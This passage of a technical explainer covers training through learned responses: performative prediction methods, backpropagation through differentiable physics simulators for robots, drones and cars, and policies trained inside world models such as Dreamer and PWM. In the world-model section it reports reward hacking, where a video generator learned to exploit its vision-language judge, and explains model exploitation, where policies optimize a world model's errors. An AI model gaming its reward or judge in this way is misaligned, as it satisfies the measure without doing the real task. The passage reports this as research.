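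E[ℓ(z; θ) (dμ/dθ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

The program averages this over the latest data, adds the direct term and updates the weights. PerfGD requires that the data come from a known family of distributions. It also needs at least as many past deployments as there are weights. The main convergence proof covers the case of one weight, one-dimensional Gaussian data with fixed variance, and a convex performative risk.

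Izzo and colleagues tested PerfGD on synthetic problems with 500 or 1,000 observations per deployment. In one problem, a seller set prices for five goods, and average demand for each fell by 1.5 units per unit of price. Gradient steps that used only the direct term approached prices of about 4.4, where average demand is zero. PerfGD approached the optimum of about 2.2, where expected revenue is about 36. Retraining in full at each step left every price at the cap of 5.

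In a spam-filter problem where spammers altered their emails in response to the filter, PerfGD's loss was about 9% lower than direct-term training's, while full retraining alternated between two worse filters. In a linear regression problem, the reduction was more than tenfold, but the problem's constants made the response unusually strong, with each unit added to the model's coefficient adding 1.67 to the true one. The stable coefficient was about 8.0 and the optimal one about −0.8.

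Cyffers and colleagues combine this use of history with the pathwise formula. In their setting, people in an unfavoured class shift their features by Πθ, where Π is a matrix of response strengths. They estimate Π by regression over past deployments. They have not proved that this version converges, but in their tests it did about as well as a version given the true Π. For known Π, they proved that the performative risk is convex for linear classifiers under common losses, however strong the response, provided the response makes classification harder (formally, Π is positive semidefinite).

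The experiments compared the methods on simulated Gaussian data and on a housing dataset in which sellers could adjust three features to make a house look expensive. With no response, all the methods performed alike on the simulated data. On the housing data, the pathwise method overtook direct-term training in average accuracy over 20 runs as the simulated response grew stronger. On seven-dimensional Gaussian data, the score-function method became too unstable to learn at some noise levels.

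PerfGD can also fail because its history contains no useful variation. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems under Performative Prediction* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two weights in which the direct term is zero at the starting point but the influence term is not. Training on the direct term alone never changes the weights. PerfGD relies on that training for its first steps, so it has no changes to learn from and also remains at the starting point.

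Their own method, published in July 2026, creates the variation deliberately. At each step it deploys the current model and 2n altered ones, estimates the data distribution's parameters under each, and calculates the slopes by finite differences. It computes the rest of the gradient from the known loss and the known family of distributions. The convergence proof covers Poisson, Bernoulli and other common distributions, and assumes a smooth response but not a convex performative risk. Another version, which has no proof, needs fewer deployments per step because it stores the slopes and updates them one weight at a time.

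Hamaguchi and colleagues ran ten trials on each of four synthetic problems with between two and ten weights. One problem was to price ten goods with Poisson demand. Prices started at a cap of 5, and average demand fell by 2 units per unit of price. Direct-term updates leave the prices at the cap, where each good brings in about 12.5. Both versions of the new method quickly approached the best price of about 3.1, which brings in about 19.5. Comparing the version that needs less computation with direct-term training gave p = 0.0020, the smallest value ten paired trials can produce, so that version did better in every trial. It also did better than full retraining in every trial on a spam-filter problem.

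When the response was a straight line, the version that needs less computation did worse in every trial than a method that fitted the line in advance and then optimized using the fit. On the problem where PerfGD got stuck, it also did worse than a method that only compared losses between deployments.

### When the assumed response is wrong

Fitting a response function in advance separates learning about people from optimizing against them. In *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023), the organisation deploys a varied set of models, fits the parameters of an assumed response function to the results, and then finds the weights with the lowest loss under the fit. The last step needs no further deployments, so a program can explore thousands of untried models.

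The resulting model's loss provably exceeds the true minimum by at most twice the sum of two errors. The statistical error comes from having limited data and, for many common response models, shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations. The misspecification error comes from assuming the wrong kind of response, and no amount of data removes it. A method that assumes no particular response avoids misspecification error but can learn extremely slowly. With ten weights and a million observations, the rate is about 0.001 for the fitted model and 0.28 for one such method, ignoring constants.

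One of their examples is a biased coin whose chance of heads is 0.5 + μθ + ηθ² when the forecast is θ. The forecaster wrongly assumes a straight line, 0.5 + βθ. Given unlimited data from forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fitted slope is μ + 0.75η. If μ is 0.05 and η is 0.3, the methods end as follows:

| Method | Forecast | True probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.222 |
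| Optimizing the fitted line | 0.806 | 0.735 | 0.200 |
| Optimizing the true curve | 1.000 | 0.850 | 0.150 |

The wrong response function still gives the forecaster a reason to exaggerate, and it lowers the loss by less than a third of the possible reduction. Getting the sign of the response wrong is worse. If the rating agency assumed that higher forecasts made a missed delivery less likely, with f(p) = 0.52 − 0.3p, its equation would be correct at the accurate forecast of 40%. But optimizing the forecast with that equation would raise it to about 42%, and the true expected loss would rise from 0.2400 to 0.2413.

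Lin and Zrnic's simulations show the same pattern as the coin example. In one test, they fitted a linear model to a quadratic response. In another, they assumed the wrong cost for changing one's features. The fitted method improved quickly in both tests, then stopped short of the optimum. Leaving out a weight that people respond to causes an error proportional to that weight's effect. Lin and Zrnic suggest using more flexible response models, such as neural networks, when data are plentiful.

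A small error in predicted outcomes doesn't always mean a small error in the chosen weights. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) bounds the distance between the best weights under the fit and the truly best weights, but only if the expected loss is strongly convex under the fit, under the true response, or both. Kehrenberg and colleagues' survey describes a precaution against errors in the fit, which is to consider a range of response functions around the best estimate and choose the model whose worst case is least bad. This protects only against responses within that range.

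## Differentiable simulators of physical systems

Robot designers usually know more about the response function than a bank or a shop does, because the laws of mechanics largely determine how a machine moves. A differentiable simulator uses those laws to compute the motion and its derivatives. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) lists Brax, DiffTaichi and Nvidia's Warp as current examples.

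Engineers use these simulators to train controllers, also called policies, which take the state of a machine and output an action, such as motor torques. A controller makes no forecast, so steering can't make it less accurate. Its purpose is to change what happens next, and the influence term is the part of the gradient that trains it to do so.

### Backpropagation through a rollout

A rollout starts from a state x₀, such as a drone's position, orientation and velocity. The controller computes an action u₀ from x₀. The simulator then computes the next state, x₁ = f(x₀, u₀), and the program adds the step's cost, c(x₀, u₀), to a running total. The cycle repeats from x₁ until the rollout ends. Many papers maximize a reward instead, which is a cost with its sign reversed.

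Backpropagation goes through these steps in reverse. Let C be the total cost, and let λₜ be the slope of all the cost from step t onwards with respect to the state xₜ. With later actions held fixed, the chain rule gives

dC/duₜ = ∂c/∂uₜ + λₜ₊₁ · ∂f/∂uₜ

λₜ = ∂c/∂xₜ + λₜ₊₁ · ∂f/∂xₜ

Each use of the second equation carries the gradients of later costs back one more step. States and actions are usually lists of numbers, so the derivatives of f are matrices, called Jacobians. The gradient of a late cost with respect to an early action therefore includes the product of all the Jacobians in between. Finally, the program multiplies each dC/duₜ by the derivative of that action with respect to the weights and adds the results.

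In the first equation, ∂c/∂uₜ is the direct term, the change in cost if the machine's motion stayed the same. The rest is the influence term. In *Learning on the Fly*, Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025) train a drone to hover at a target. The reward penalizes distance from the target, movement, and any departure from the action that balances gravity. If training used only the direct term, the drone would learn to balance gravity wherever it was and would never fly to the target.

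### How far ahead the controller learns to look

In the simplest example, the state x and the action u are single numbers, and the next state is x′ = ax + u. Each later step multiplies the action's effect by a. If the cost depends only on the state after 50 steps, the gradient for the first action is a⁴⁹ times the gradient for the last. That factor is about 107 if a is 1.1 and about 0.006 if a is 0.9. Researchers call the first case an exploding gradient and the second a vanishing gradient.

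These figures change if the controller reacts to the state. If it adds a correction of −0.2x at every step, a system with a = 1.1 behaves like one with a = 0.9, and adding some amount to the first action changes the final state by 0.006 times that amount instead of 107 times. The same system can therefore produce exploding gradients early in training and vanishing gradients once the controller has stabilized it.

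The usual remedy is to shorten the rollout, but this also changes what the controller learns. Suppose an action raises the loss by 1 immediately and lowers it by 3 twenty steps later. Training discourages the action if the rollout is ten steps long, because only the first effect is included, but encourages it if the rollout is thirty steps long and includes both.

Short Horizon Actor-Critic (SHAC), a widely used method from 2022, partly makes up for the missing steps with a critic, a network that predicts the total future reward from the state in which the rollout ends. The program differentiates through this prediction, so later consequences still affect the controller's training, but only those the critic has learned to predict.

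*Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation* (Georgiev, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) varied the length of SHAC's rollouts on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot rewarded for running fast. Rewards were highest at about 28 steps, roughly one cycle of the robot's gait.

### Contacts and thresholds

Suppose a robot throws a ball at a low wall and scores 1 if the ball clears it and 0 otherwise. The controller sets an aim θ, random noise w with a standard deviation of 1 disturbs the throw, and the ball clears the wall if θ + w is at least zero. At θ = 0, it clears the wall half the time, and the average score rises by about 0.4 per unit of θ. But the pathwise gradient is zero in every simulated throw, as it was in the example of deliveries that either arrive or don't. A physics simulator also rarely has a formula for the average score that the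 program could differentiate instead.

*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) uses a step function like this one to show that the pathwise gradient can be biased, meaning wrong on average. The error is hard to notice because every sample gives the same gradient, so the measured variance is zero. The score-function gradient remains correct on average because it uses only the scores.

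Many simulators replace such jumps with steep ramps. If the score rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.01, about one throw in 250 lands on the ramp and has a slope of 100, while all the others have a slope of zero. The average slope over many throws is now 0.4, which is correct. But about two-thirds of batches of 100 throws contain no throw on the ramp, so they give a gradient of zero with no variation between throws to suggest an error. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias.

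Pathwise gradients can also be too noisy to use. Simulators often model a collision as a very stiff spring being compressed, so a small change in position causes a large change in force. In one of the paper's tests, a program chose the forces on one block to make that block push a second one to a target over 200 steps. The pathwise gradient did better with a spring constant of 10, and the score-function gradient did better with a constant of 1,000. For a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, the pathwise gradient became noisier than the score-function gradient as the rollout grew longer. The score-function gradient's variance also grows with rollout length and the number of action dimensions, but the upper bound on that variance doesn't depend on how large the simulator's derivatives are.

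In several tasks, the pathwise method ended with a worse solution than the score-function method. In one, a ball had to hit a pivoting bar to make it spin. The pathwise method kept adjusting the ball's path to transfer more momentum until the ball missed the bar, and the method couldn't recover. In a tennis-like game with a 21-parameter controller, the pathwise method missed many balls that the score-function method learned to return.

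### Blending the two estimators

Suh and colleagues combine the two gradients:

g = α · g_pathwise + (1 − α) · g_score

The method chooses α by giving more weight to whichever gradient varies less between samples, subject to a limit. The difference between the two gradients, multiplied by α, plus a margin for error in the score-function estimate, must not exceed a tolerance γ. Without this limit, the useless gradient in the throwing example would get all the weight, because it has no variance. If there are too few samples to satisfy the limit, the program uses the score-function gradient alone. The blend avoided the pathwise method's failures in the momentum, friction and tennis tasks, and in the last two it learned slightly faster than the score-function method.

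In April 2026, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues repeated these experiments in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* and found that they had to tune the tolerance separately for each task, using values from 0.005 to 100 million. With small batches, the method also tended to stop using the pathwise gradient where it was accurate.

Their replacement compares how much the scores and the gradients vary. If scores differ widely between samples and a steady slope doesn't explain the differences, the gradients should differ too. In the throwing example at θ = 0, the scores have a variance of 0.25, so at the paper's standard setting the test requires the gradients to have a variance of at least 0.35. Their variance is zero, so the program falls back on the score-function gradient. The same setting worked on all the tasks from the 2022 paper,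 and results barely changed over most of the setting's possible range.

Onoda and colleagues then asked whether bias is the main obstacle in more typical robot simulations. They tested the methods on a one-legged robot called Hopper, on Ant, and on CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart. They made contacts stiffer than in an earlier study, by 10 times for Ant and 50 times for Hopper. A simple blend that set α by variance alone, separately for each time step and action dimension, had the best results on Ant and Hopper. On CartPole, every method except the pure score-function gradient reached a similar reward. Adding the 2022 paper's check for bias did not improve on ordinary variance weighting. Noise was therefore a bigger problem than bias on these benchmarks, although a method that uses only variance can still fail, as in the throwing and tennis examples.

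### Legged robots

Walking is a hard test for pathwise gradients because it involves constant contact with the ground. The standard alternative in robotics is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a score-function method that treats the simulator as a black box.

Georgiev and colleagues proved an upper bound on the gap between the pathwise and score-function estimates. Part of the bound grows as H · Bᴴ⁻¹, where H is the number of steps and B is an upper limit on the simulator's slopes. With 50 steps and B = 1.1, Bᴴ⁻¹ is about 107, as before, and stiff contacts make B much larger. Their first method ended each rollout at the moment of stiff contact. This doesn't suit thousands of parallel simulations, since each would end at a different time, so their main method adjusts one shared rollout length during training to limit the stiffness of the contacts it includes.

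The table gives final rewards in five running tasks as multiples of PPO's reward.

| Simulated robot | Action dimensions | SHAC, fixed length | Adaptive length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| Ant | 8 | 1.16 | 1.41 |
| Anymal, a quadruped | 12 | 1.26 | 1.46 |
| Humanoid | 21 | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| Muscle-driven human legs | 152 | 1.44 | 1.64 |

On Ant, PPO still trailed the adaptive method after three billion simulation steps, about 100 times as many as the adaptive method used. The adaptive length accounted for most of the improvement over SHAC on this task. Fixing the length at 29 steps, where the adaptive version ended up, gave only 1.23, which suggests that the best length changes during training. These experiments ran only in a simulator with softened contacts.

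Controllers trained with softened contacts can fail outside the simulator they were trained in. Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bundled Contact Gradients*, trained a simulated Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, to run, jump, fight and dance on ground of varying stiffness, then tested the controllers in MuJoCo, a separate physics simulator. After training on the softest ground, the robot fell in all 20 test runs. After training on ground twice as stiff, it fell in 16, and on ground six times as stiff, it never fell. On the softest ground, its feet had sunk 11 to 14 millimetres deeper during training than they did in MuJoCo.

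Aditya and colleagues also object to ending rollouts at stiff contacts because this discards information about how an action affects motion through the contact. Their method keeps the ground stiff and averages the gradients. When a foot strikes the ground with a force above 400 newtons, the program creates ten copies of the robot with slightly different foot positions and velocities. It simulates them for two control steps, averages their states and continues from the average.

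The method reached rewards comparable to PPO's with less than a tenth of the simulated experience, while ordinary SHAC stalled at low rewards. After transfer to MuJoCo, its average position error for the fighting motion was 13.5 centimetres, compared with 34.3 for PPO, and its error was also lower for running and dancing. PPO had a slightly lower error for jumping, but its robot did not leave the ground. The new controllers also worked on a real G1 without further training. The researchers know of no earlier transfer of this kind from a differentiable simulator to a real humanoid. Their evidence from the real robot consists of videos, and they did not report error measurements for it.

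*∇PO* (November 2026) reports the fastest results so far. It traces the exploding gradients to isolated samples. In one batch of 131,072, a single sample's gradient was 2.2 billion times the median, while the 99.9th percentile stayed at its usual level. The standard safeguard scales down the whole batch until its total gradient is an acceptable size, which shrinks every other sample's gradient to almost nothing. *∇PO* instead limits each sample's gradient to three times the median. When the researchers removed this limit, every training run collapsed.

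*∇PO* trained a single controller to reproduce 40 recorded human motions, about two and a half hours in total. Training took 1.5 minutes on one graphics card to reach a score that a PPO run first reached after 5 hours. The controller's score levelled off at 0.929, where 1 is perfect, while three longer PPO runs ended at about 0.78. Both methods ran in a faster simulator that the researchers had written, so the simulator doesn't explain the difference. Two controllers from earlier versions of the method, one trained for 9.8 minutes and the other for 3 hours, each completed seven trials on a real G1 robot without falling, with a slack safety strap attached.

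Limiting each sample's gradient would not fix the throwing example. Nearly every throw on the steep ramp has a slope of zero, so the median is zero and the rule would remove the rare slopes of 100 that contain the whole signal. The success of *∇PO* suggests that the controller needs little from the extreme samples in humanoid motion.

Another difficulty is that the gradient for reaching towards a box may be zero, because moving a robot's hand slightly closer doesn't move the box until they touch. *∇PO* can add an artificial push whose value is zero but whose slope isn't, the reverse of a stop-gradient. This leaves the simulated motion unchanged but makes the gradient favour approaching the box. In a box-pushing task, it reduced the final position error from 4.6 to 3.8 centimetres.

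*∇PO* reached 80% of the best known reward sooner than PPO on 14 of 16 standard control tasks. On one version of Hopper, PPO was faster and reached a higher final reward (3,589 versus 2,716). Tasks that give no reward until the controller succeeds remain difficult, because the pathwise gradient is zero until the first reward.

### Drones

A drone in free flight makes no contact with other objects, so it avoids most of these problems. *DiffContact* (2026) notes that differentiable flight models have already produced controllers for real quadrotors (four-rotor drones). In *DiffAero*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report training robust flight controllers in hours on consumer hardware and testing them in real flights.

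Pan and colleagues continue training the controller while the drone is in the air. They begin with simple equations that treat the drone as a point mass. During flight, a small network learns the difference between the predicted and measured acceleration, which captures effects such as wind or an added load. The controller then trains in the corrected simulator, and the drone switches to the new weights in flight. The simulator uses the network's correction to compute the motion, but backpropagation passes only through the simple equations, which makes training faster.

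The controller can adapt to a new disturbance within five seconds of training. Under a large disturbance, its average distance from the hovering target was 0.105 metres, compared with 1.228 metres without adaptation. A conventional adaptive controller averaged 0.552 metres, and a controller trained with PPO to handle many disturbances averaged 0.231 metres. With no disturbance, the PPO controller was slightly better, averaging 0.013 metres compared with 0.015 for the new controller, so the new controller's advantage comes from adapting to conditions that earlier training didn't cover.

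The equations of flight don't describe other moving objects. *DiffDreamer* (2026) therefore uses a differentiable simulator for the drone's own body and a learned world model for things such as moving gates. The researchers call their real flights a proof of concept. These flights relied on external cameras to track the drone and the gates.

### Cars

Driving controllers can be trained on fixed labels or through a simulator. Behaviour cloning trains a controller to copy the steering and acceleration of recorded human drivers. A small steering error receives the same penalty whether it leaves the car in its lane or takes it off the road. *Unlocking Efficient Vehicle Dynamics Modeling via Analytic World Models* (Nachkov, Paudel and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the controller by applying its actions in Waymax, a differentiable driving simulator, and measuring the distance between the simulated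 car and the human driver's position at the same moment. Backpropagation carries this error through the equations of the car's motion to the controller. The human's path is still a fixed target, but the error now depends on where the controller's actions take the car.

| Training method | Average distance from the human driver | Scenarios with a collision | Scenarios with the car off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
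| Behaviour cloning | 3.60 m | 11.2% | 13.6% |
| Deep Q-network, a trial-and-error method | 9.83 m | 6.5% | 3.7% |
| Through the simulator | 1.81 m | 6.7% | 2.6% |

The trial-and-error method had slightly fewer collisions, though it strayed much further from the human driver's path. The loss for training through the simulator doesn't penalize collisions directly, so the controller learns to avoid them only by staying close to the paths of human drivers who avoided them.

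All these tests took place in simulation, where the other vehicles replay recorded journeys whatever the controlled car does. The controller therefore gets no practice with drivers who react to it. No gradient flows from its actions to the other vehicles' driving either, so training never pushes it to make another driver brake or give way.

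## Learned world models and the policies trained inside them

Engineers have equations for how a car moves, but not for how another driver reacts or how a towel folds. A neural network called a world model can learn to predict these from recordings of actions and what followed them. Because backpropagation works through any neural network, the world model provides derivatives as well as predictions. A policy can therefore train inside it much as in a differentiable simulator.

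*Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Ma, Ni and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of training a policy through a learned model to Paul Werbos in 1974 and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1990. Around 1989, Derrick Nguyen and Bernard Widrow used it to back a simulated trailer truck up to a loading dock. One network learned to predict the truck's next position. A second network learned to steer by backpropagating the final parking error through the first network, one step at a time.

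Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart described the general problem in 1992 as learning from a distal teacher, who specifies the desired outcome but not the action that produces it. Their method measured the error in the real outcome and used the world model only to determine which way to change the action, so a rough model could still train an accurate controller. In Schmidhuber's 1990 design, the world model also predicted reward, so the controller could train on predictions alone. Most current systems do the same. They need much less real experience, but they lose the correction that real outcomes provide.

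### Two losses, kept apart

The first loss fits the world model to recorded transitions. If a recording contains a state sₜ, an action aₜ and the next state sₜ₊₁, a simple version is

L_model(φ) = Σ ‖sₜ₊₁ − f(sₜ, aₜ; φ)‖²

where φ stands for the world model's weights. The recorded next states are fixed labels, so this is ordinary supervised learning. The second loss trains the policy π, with weights θ, on predicted reward:

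L_policy(θ) = −Σ r(ŝₜ), where aₜ = π(ŝₜ; θ) and ŝₜ₊₁ = f(ŝₜ, aₜ; φ)

The hats mark predicted states. This loss also depends on φ, so a careless programmer could let it update the world model too.

Suppose a robot has to slide a box to a mark 10 metres away with a single push. A push of force u moves the box 0.5u metres. The loss is the squared distance from the mark plus 0.25u² for effort. The world model predicts a distance of φu and has correctly learned from recordings that φ is 0.5. Inside the model, the policy's loss is

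(10 − φu)² + 0.25u²

With φ fixed at 0.5, training settles on a force of 10. The box moves 5 metres and the loss is 50, the lowest the robot can achieve in reality. But the slope of the loss with respect to φ is −100, so a gradient descent step on φ would increase φ. The predicted loss would then fall because the model would wrongly predict that a gentler push is enough.

| Metres per unit of force, according to the model | Force chosen | Predicted loss | Real loss |
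|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 10.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 64.0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 90.5 |

The fix is to use φ when calculating the gradient for u, but leave φ unchanged. Putting a stop-gradient around the predicted position instead would remove the influence term and leave only the penalty for effort, so the robot would learn not to push.

Some researchers train video world models on reward so that the generated videos show tasks done correctly. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) describes videos that earned high rewards but violated the task's real objective. In *Wan-R1* (2026), a video generator had to draw a route through a maze, and a vision-language model judged whether it had succeeded. The generator learned to exploit the judge. Training was more stable with rewards based on the route itself, including credit for partial progress.

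In a language model, by contrast, the policy and the world model are the same network, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. Training on reward therefore changes the weights that also produce the network's predictions.

### From derivatives to samples: the Dreamer line

The best-known agents of this kind are those in the Dreamer series. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first one, which learns control tasks from images. It encodes each image as a compact list of numbers and predicts how the list will change. The policy trains on rollouts of these predictions, which the papers call imagination.

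The first Dreamer uses a pathwise gradient. The policy's action is tanh(μ + σε), where the policy network computes μ and σ, and ε is random noise that doesn't depend on the weights. The action, the predicted states and the predicted rewards are all differentiable, so Dreamer backpropagates through the whole rollout, leaving the world model's weights unchanged. On 20 simulated control tasks, it averaged a score of 823 after 5 million steps, compared with 786 after 100 million steps for the best method without a world model.

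Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, changed the encoding in DreamerV2 to a set of categories. Drawing a category is a jump, which has no useful slope, so the program uses a straight-through gradient. It computes

sample + probabilities − stop-gradient(probabilities)

The last two terms cancel in value, so the result equals the sampled category, but its gradient is that of the probabilities. This gradient has low variance but is wrong on average. Hafner and colleagues found that the score-function gradient worked substantially better on Atari games, which have discrete actions such as button presses, while backpropagation through the dynamics worked substantially better on robot control, which has continuous actions.

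The first version of DreamerV3 (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*) kept this division, but the revised version uses the score-function gradient for both kinds of action. Later papers are sometimes unclear on this point, so their readers may believe that DreamerV3 always backpropagates through its world model.

| Version | Continuous actions | Discrete actions |
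|---|---|---|
| Dreamer (2019) | Pathwise | Pathwise, straight-through |
| DreamerV2 (2020) | Pathwise | Score-function |
| DreamerV3, first version (2023) | Pathwise | Score-function |
| DreamerV3, revised | Score-function | Score-function |
| Dreamer 4 (2025) | Not used | Sampled, using only the sign of the result |

Sampling doesn't remove the influence term, as with the rating agency's randomized forecasts. The training program estimates the term from the model's predicted rewards instead of its slopes.

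Encoding images creates another opportunity for steering, because the world model computes the codes that it then has to predict. If it gave every image the same code, its predictions would be perfect but the codes would carry no information about the images. DreamerV3 limits this steering but still allows a little of it, by splitting the prediction loss into two parts. One part trains the predictor, with a stop-gradient around the code. The other part, with a tenth of the weight, trains the code to be more predictable, with a stop-gradient around the predictor. Both parts switch off once the mismatch between code and prediction is small, and a separate loss trains the codes to contain enough information to reconstruct the image.

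*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, the latest version of Dreamer. Its world model is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, trained on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft. After each rollout, the program compares the return from each state with the critic's prediction. It makes an action more likely if the return was higher than predicted and less likely otherwise, regardless of the size of the difference. A penalty also keeps the policy close to one that imitates the human players.

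Hafner and colleagues freeze the transformer during this stage and take two other precautions against the model predicting success too often. They withhold the agent's task from the part of the network that predicts the future, so the name of a task cannot make its success look more likely. They also apply the prediction loss only to the half of the training sequences drawn uniformly from play, and not to the half that shows players completing a task, to avoid what they call "optimistic generations".

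Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft without playing the real game. In 1,000 test episodes of 60 minutes each, it made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, compared with 11% for an imitation agent built on Google's Gemma 3 model. It was the first agent to find diamonds after learning from recorded data alone, which it did in 0.7% of episodes.

### The critic as a compressed model

DreamerV3's rollouts last 16 steps, but its discount factor is 0.997, so a reward 16 steps away counts about 95% as much as an immediate one. If rewards arrive at a steady rate, the first 16 steps contain about 5% of the discounted total, and the critic has to predict the rest. Most of what such a policy learns about distant consequences therefore comes from the critic, and the world model contributes mainly by predicting which state the critic will evaluate.

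A critic can also replace the world model entirely. Let Q(s, a) be the critic's prediction of the total future reward after action a in state s. If the policy outputs a = μ(s; θ) with no randomness, the chain rule gives

∇J(θ) = E[∇μ(s; θ) · ∂Q/∂a]

This is the deterministic policy gradient, which David Silver and colleagues published in 2014. The widely used methods DDPG and SAC train their policies through a critic in this way. Hafner and colleagues note that these methods don't use gradients through the transitions between states.

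In the box example, the correct critic is Q(u) = −100 + 10u − 0.5u², the negative of the loss. Its slope is 10 − u, so at a force of 4 the slope is +6 and training makes the robot push harder. The critic doesn't need to represent where the box will end up. It reduces all the consequences of an action to one number, so differentiating it takes little compute, but it is hard to reuse. If someone moves the mark to 6 metres, the world model remains correct, but the critic has to learn new values.

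Researchers call DDPG and SAC model-free because neither predicts states. Their policy gradients still include the influence term, because they pass through the critic, a learned, differentiable estimate of an action's consequences. The policy's loss must not update the critic either, because the update could lower that loss by making the critic predict high rewards for everything. In DreamerV3, random initial weights could make the critic and the reward predictor forecast large rewards and so delay learning, so Hafner and colleagues initialized the output weights of both to zero.

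### Smooth models and accurate models

The agent TD-MPC2 uses its world model to search for good actions before each move, but trains its policy only through the critic. *PWM* (Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues, 2024) uses the same world model but trains policies by backpropagating through it. The method trains the world model once on recorded data from many tasks, then trains a separate policy for each task by differentiating through 16 predicted steps, with a critic at the end.

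On a set of 80 simulated tasks, PWM achieved up to 27% more reward than TD-MPC2. Each policy took less than ten minutes to train, and PWM needed no search when choosing actions. The comparison favours PWM in one respect, because PWM had a separate policy for each task while TD-MPC2 learned a single policy for all of them. When Georgiev and colleagues trained a single PWM policy for 30 tasks, it performed poorly, as did TD-MPC2 without its search.

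They also found that policies trained in more accurate world models performed worse. In their simplest demonstration, a program searches for the angle that throws a ball farthest. A wall stops low throws, so the distance jumps at the angle where the ball just clears it. The program runs gradient descent from the same starting angle on the true distance function and on two neural networks that approximate it. One network uses the standard ReLU activation function, and the other uses SimNorm, which constrains its internal values and makes its output smoother.

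| What the program differentiates | Model error | Shortfall from the best throw |
|---|---|---|
| True function | 0 | 16.85 |
| ReLU network | 0.71 | 16.05 |
| SimNorm network | 1.13 | 3.47 |

The ReLU network fits the distances better than the SimNorm network, but it has a dip where gradient descent gets stuck. The SimNorm network slopes towards good throws over a wider range of angles.

A world model's predictions can be accurate while their slopes are badly wrong. Suppose a prediction differs from the truth by 0.01 × sin(1000u). It is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope with respect to u can be wrong by 10. These ripples would barely affect a score-function gradient but could make a pathwise gradient useless. Smoothing the model removes the ripples, even if it adds a larger error that changes slowly.

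The pattern also appeared in simulated robots. On Ant, the four-legged robot from the earlier simulator tests, the researchers trained three world models of increasing smoothness. The smoother models had higher prediction error but produced policies with higher final reward, although policies improved faster at first in the less smooth models. They report the same trend on Hopper, Anymal and Humanoid. When they made Hopper's contacts stiffer, SHAC, which differentiates through the simulator, lost 48% of its reward, while PWM's reward stayed about the same.

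PWM's average reward exceeded SHAC's on three of the five running tasks: by 18% on Hopper, 26% on Ant and 3% on Humanoid. It was lower on Anymal and on the muscle-driven human legs. The adaptive-length version of SHAC, from some of the same researchers, beat PWM on every task except Hopper and Ant. PWM's world models had also learned from 20,480 SHAC-generated episodes per task, including SHAC's best ones, so simulator gradients had already found much of the good behaviour in the training data. The results are stronger evidence for smoothing a learned model than for replacing a good simulator.

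### Long rollouts through transformers

According to Ma and colleagues, most attempts to backpropagate through world models have failed beyond a few dozen steps. Transformers seemed likely to help because they connect each output directly to every earlier input. A typical transformer world model predicts the next state from all previous states and actions, but during a rollout those previous states are themselves predictions. An early action therefore affects a late state both directly and through every chain of predictions in between. Ma and colleagues call these indirect routes circuitous gradient paths.

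Ma and colleagues prove that the policy's gradient can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if every slope inside the transformer has a fixed limit. Suppose raising any one earlier action or state by 1 directly raises the transformer's next prediction by 0.1. Raising the first action by 1 then raises the second state by 0.1 and the third by 0.11, of which 0.1 is direct and 0.01 comes through the second state. Each further step multiplies the total effect by 1.1, so the effect is 9.7 on the 50th state and about 1,140 on the 100th.

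Their alternative, an Actions World Model, predicts each future state from only the starting state and the sequence of actions. No predicted state goes back into the model, so every gradient passes through the model only once. In the example, the first action's effect would remain 0.1 at every later state. The policy still reads the predicted states when choosing its actions, but a stop-gradient blocks the gradient path from those states to its later choices. The stop-gradient made no difference to performance in their tests.

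On a chaotic double pendulum, training succeeded with the actions-only transformer but failed with both a standard one-step model and a transformer that read earlier states. In some chaotic or non-differentiable problems, the learned model gave better gradients than the simulator it had learned from. The actions-only transformer also produced better policies than the competing methods on a set of realistic long tasks. The theory assumes a deterministic world, in which the starting state and the actions determine everything else.

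### Exploiting the model's errors

A policy trained on predicted reward optimizes the effects that the model predicts its actions will have. Suppose the recordings in the box example contain only pushes of up to 8 units, and a carpet just past the 4-metre point stops the box. The model fits every recording perfectly and extends the same straight line to harder pushes. It predicts a loss of 52 for a force of 8 and 50 for a force of 10, so the policy learns to use 10. In reality, the harder push still moves the box only 4 metres, and the loss is 61. At a force of 9, the predicted loss falls by 1 per extra unit of force, while the real loss rises by 4.5.

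Researchers call this model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way. The paper proves that this is nearly unavoidable in environments with finitely many states and actions. If the available policies include a continuous range, a world model must either rank them all as the real environment does, rate them all equal, or reverse at least one pair. The result still holds among policies that are already close to the best. It doesn't show that training will find the reversed pair, or that the reversal will be large.

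The paper also calculates how far ahead a policy can safely plan. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions, and let each reward lie between 0 and 1. Planning looks ahead by an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, where γ is the discount factor. A reversal of more than ε, measured in total reward under both the model and reality, is impossible if the effective horizon is at most

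H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

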